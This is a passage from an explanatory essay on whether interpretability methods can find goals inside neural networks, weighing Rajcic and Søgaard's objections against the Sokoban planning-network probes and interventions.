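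Looking inside the network avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. In a 2024 study discussed by Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on activations from networks trained with either sparse loss functions (roughly, feedback on a few outcomes) or dense ones (feedback at most steps). They took sparse training to correspond to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method relies on the classifier generalising from examples of goal-directed systems. Without an exact criterion for goal-directedness, it is hard to check whether the classifier is right about a new system.

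The Sokoban network, for example, was trained with a penalty for every step and a bonus for every box on a target, so its feedback was fairly dense. A classifier that had learned to recognise sparse training might well label the network as not goal-directed, even though it plans.

Their other objections are more general. Two networks, or two parts of one network, could pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one might fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. They also cite research that found activity in mouse brains tracking progress through a task. Such activity could guide an animal to a goal without a separate representation of the goal.

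To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, although they concede that the choice of classifier might explain the result.

This experiment is weak evidence against the Sokoban results. Its classifier used raw weights, while the Sokoban probes used activations. A layer of ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, so the same solution can give a weight-based classifier completely different inputs. The networks in the experiment also only sorted points into categories, so they had no actions to plan.

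The interventions answer part of the objection. If someone can read a route from the network, replace it and watch the player follow the new one, the route is more than a convenient description. The four additional Sokoban networks also suggest that the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run, although all five networks had the same design. Nobody has yet made an equally precise intervention on GPT-OSS-20B, so the objection is stronger there.

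Even the Sokoban interventions identify the network's plans but not its goals. "Get every box onto a target", "finish the level" and "collect the final reward" lead to the same routes in ordinary levels. Changing a planned route shows that the network uses it to choose moves, but not which of these goals it has. To tell the goals apart, an experimenter would have to build levels in which they require different moves, such as one that ends when the player reaches a door while some boxes are still off their targets. A network that had never seen such a door might ignore it whatever its goal was, so this test would need further training, which could change the goal.
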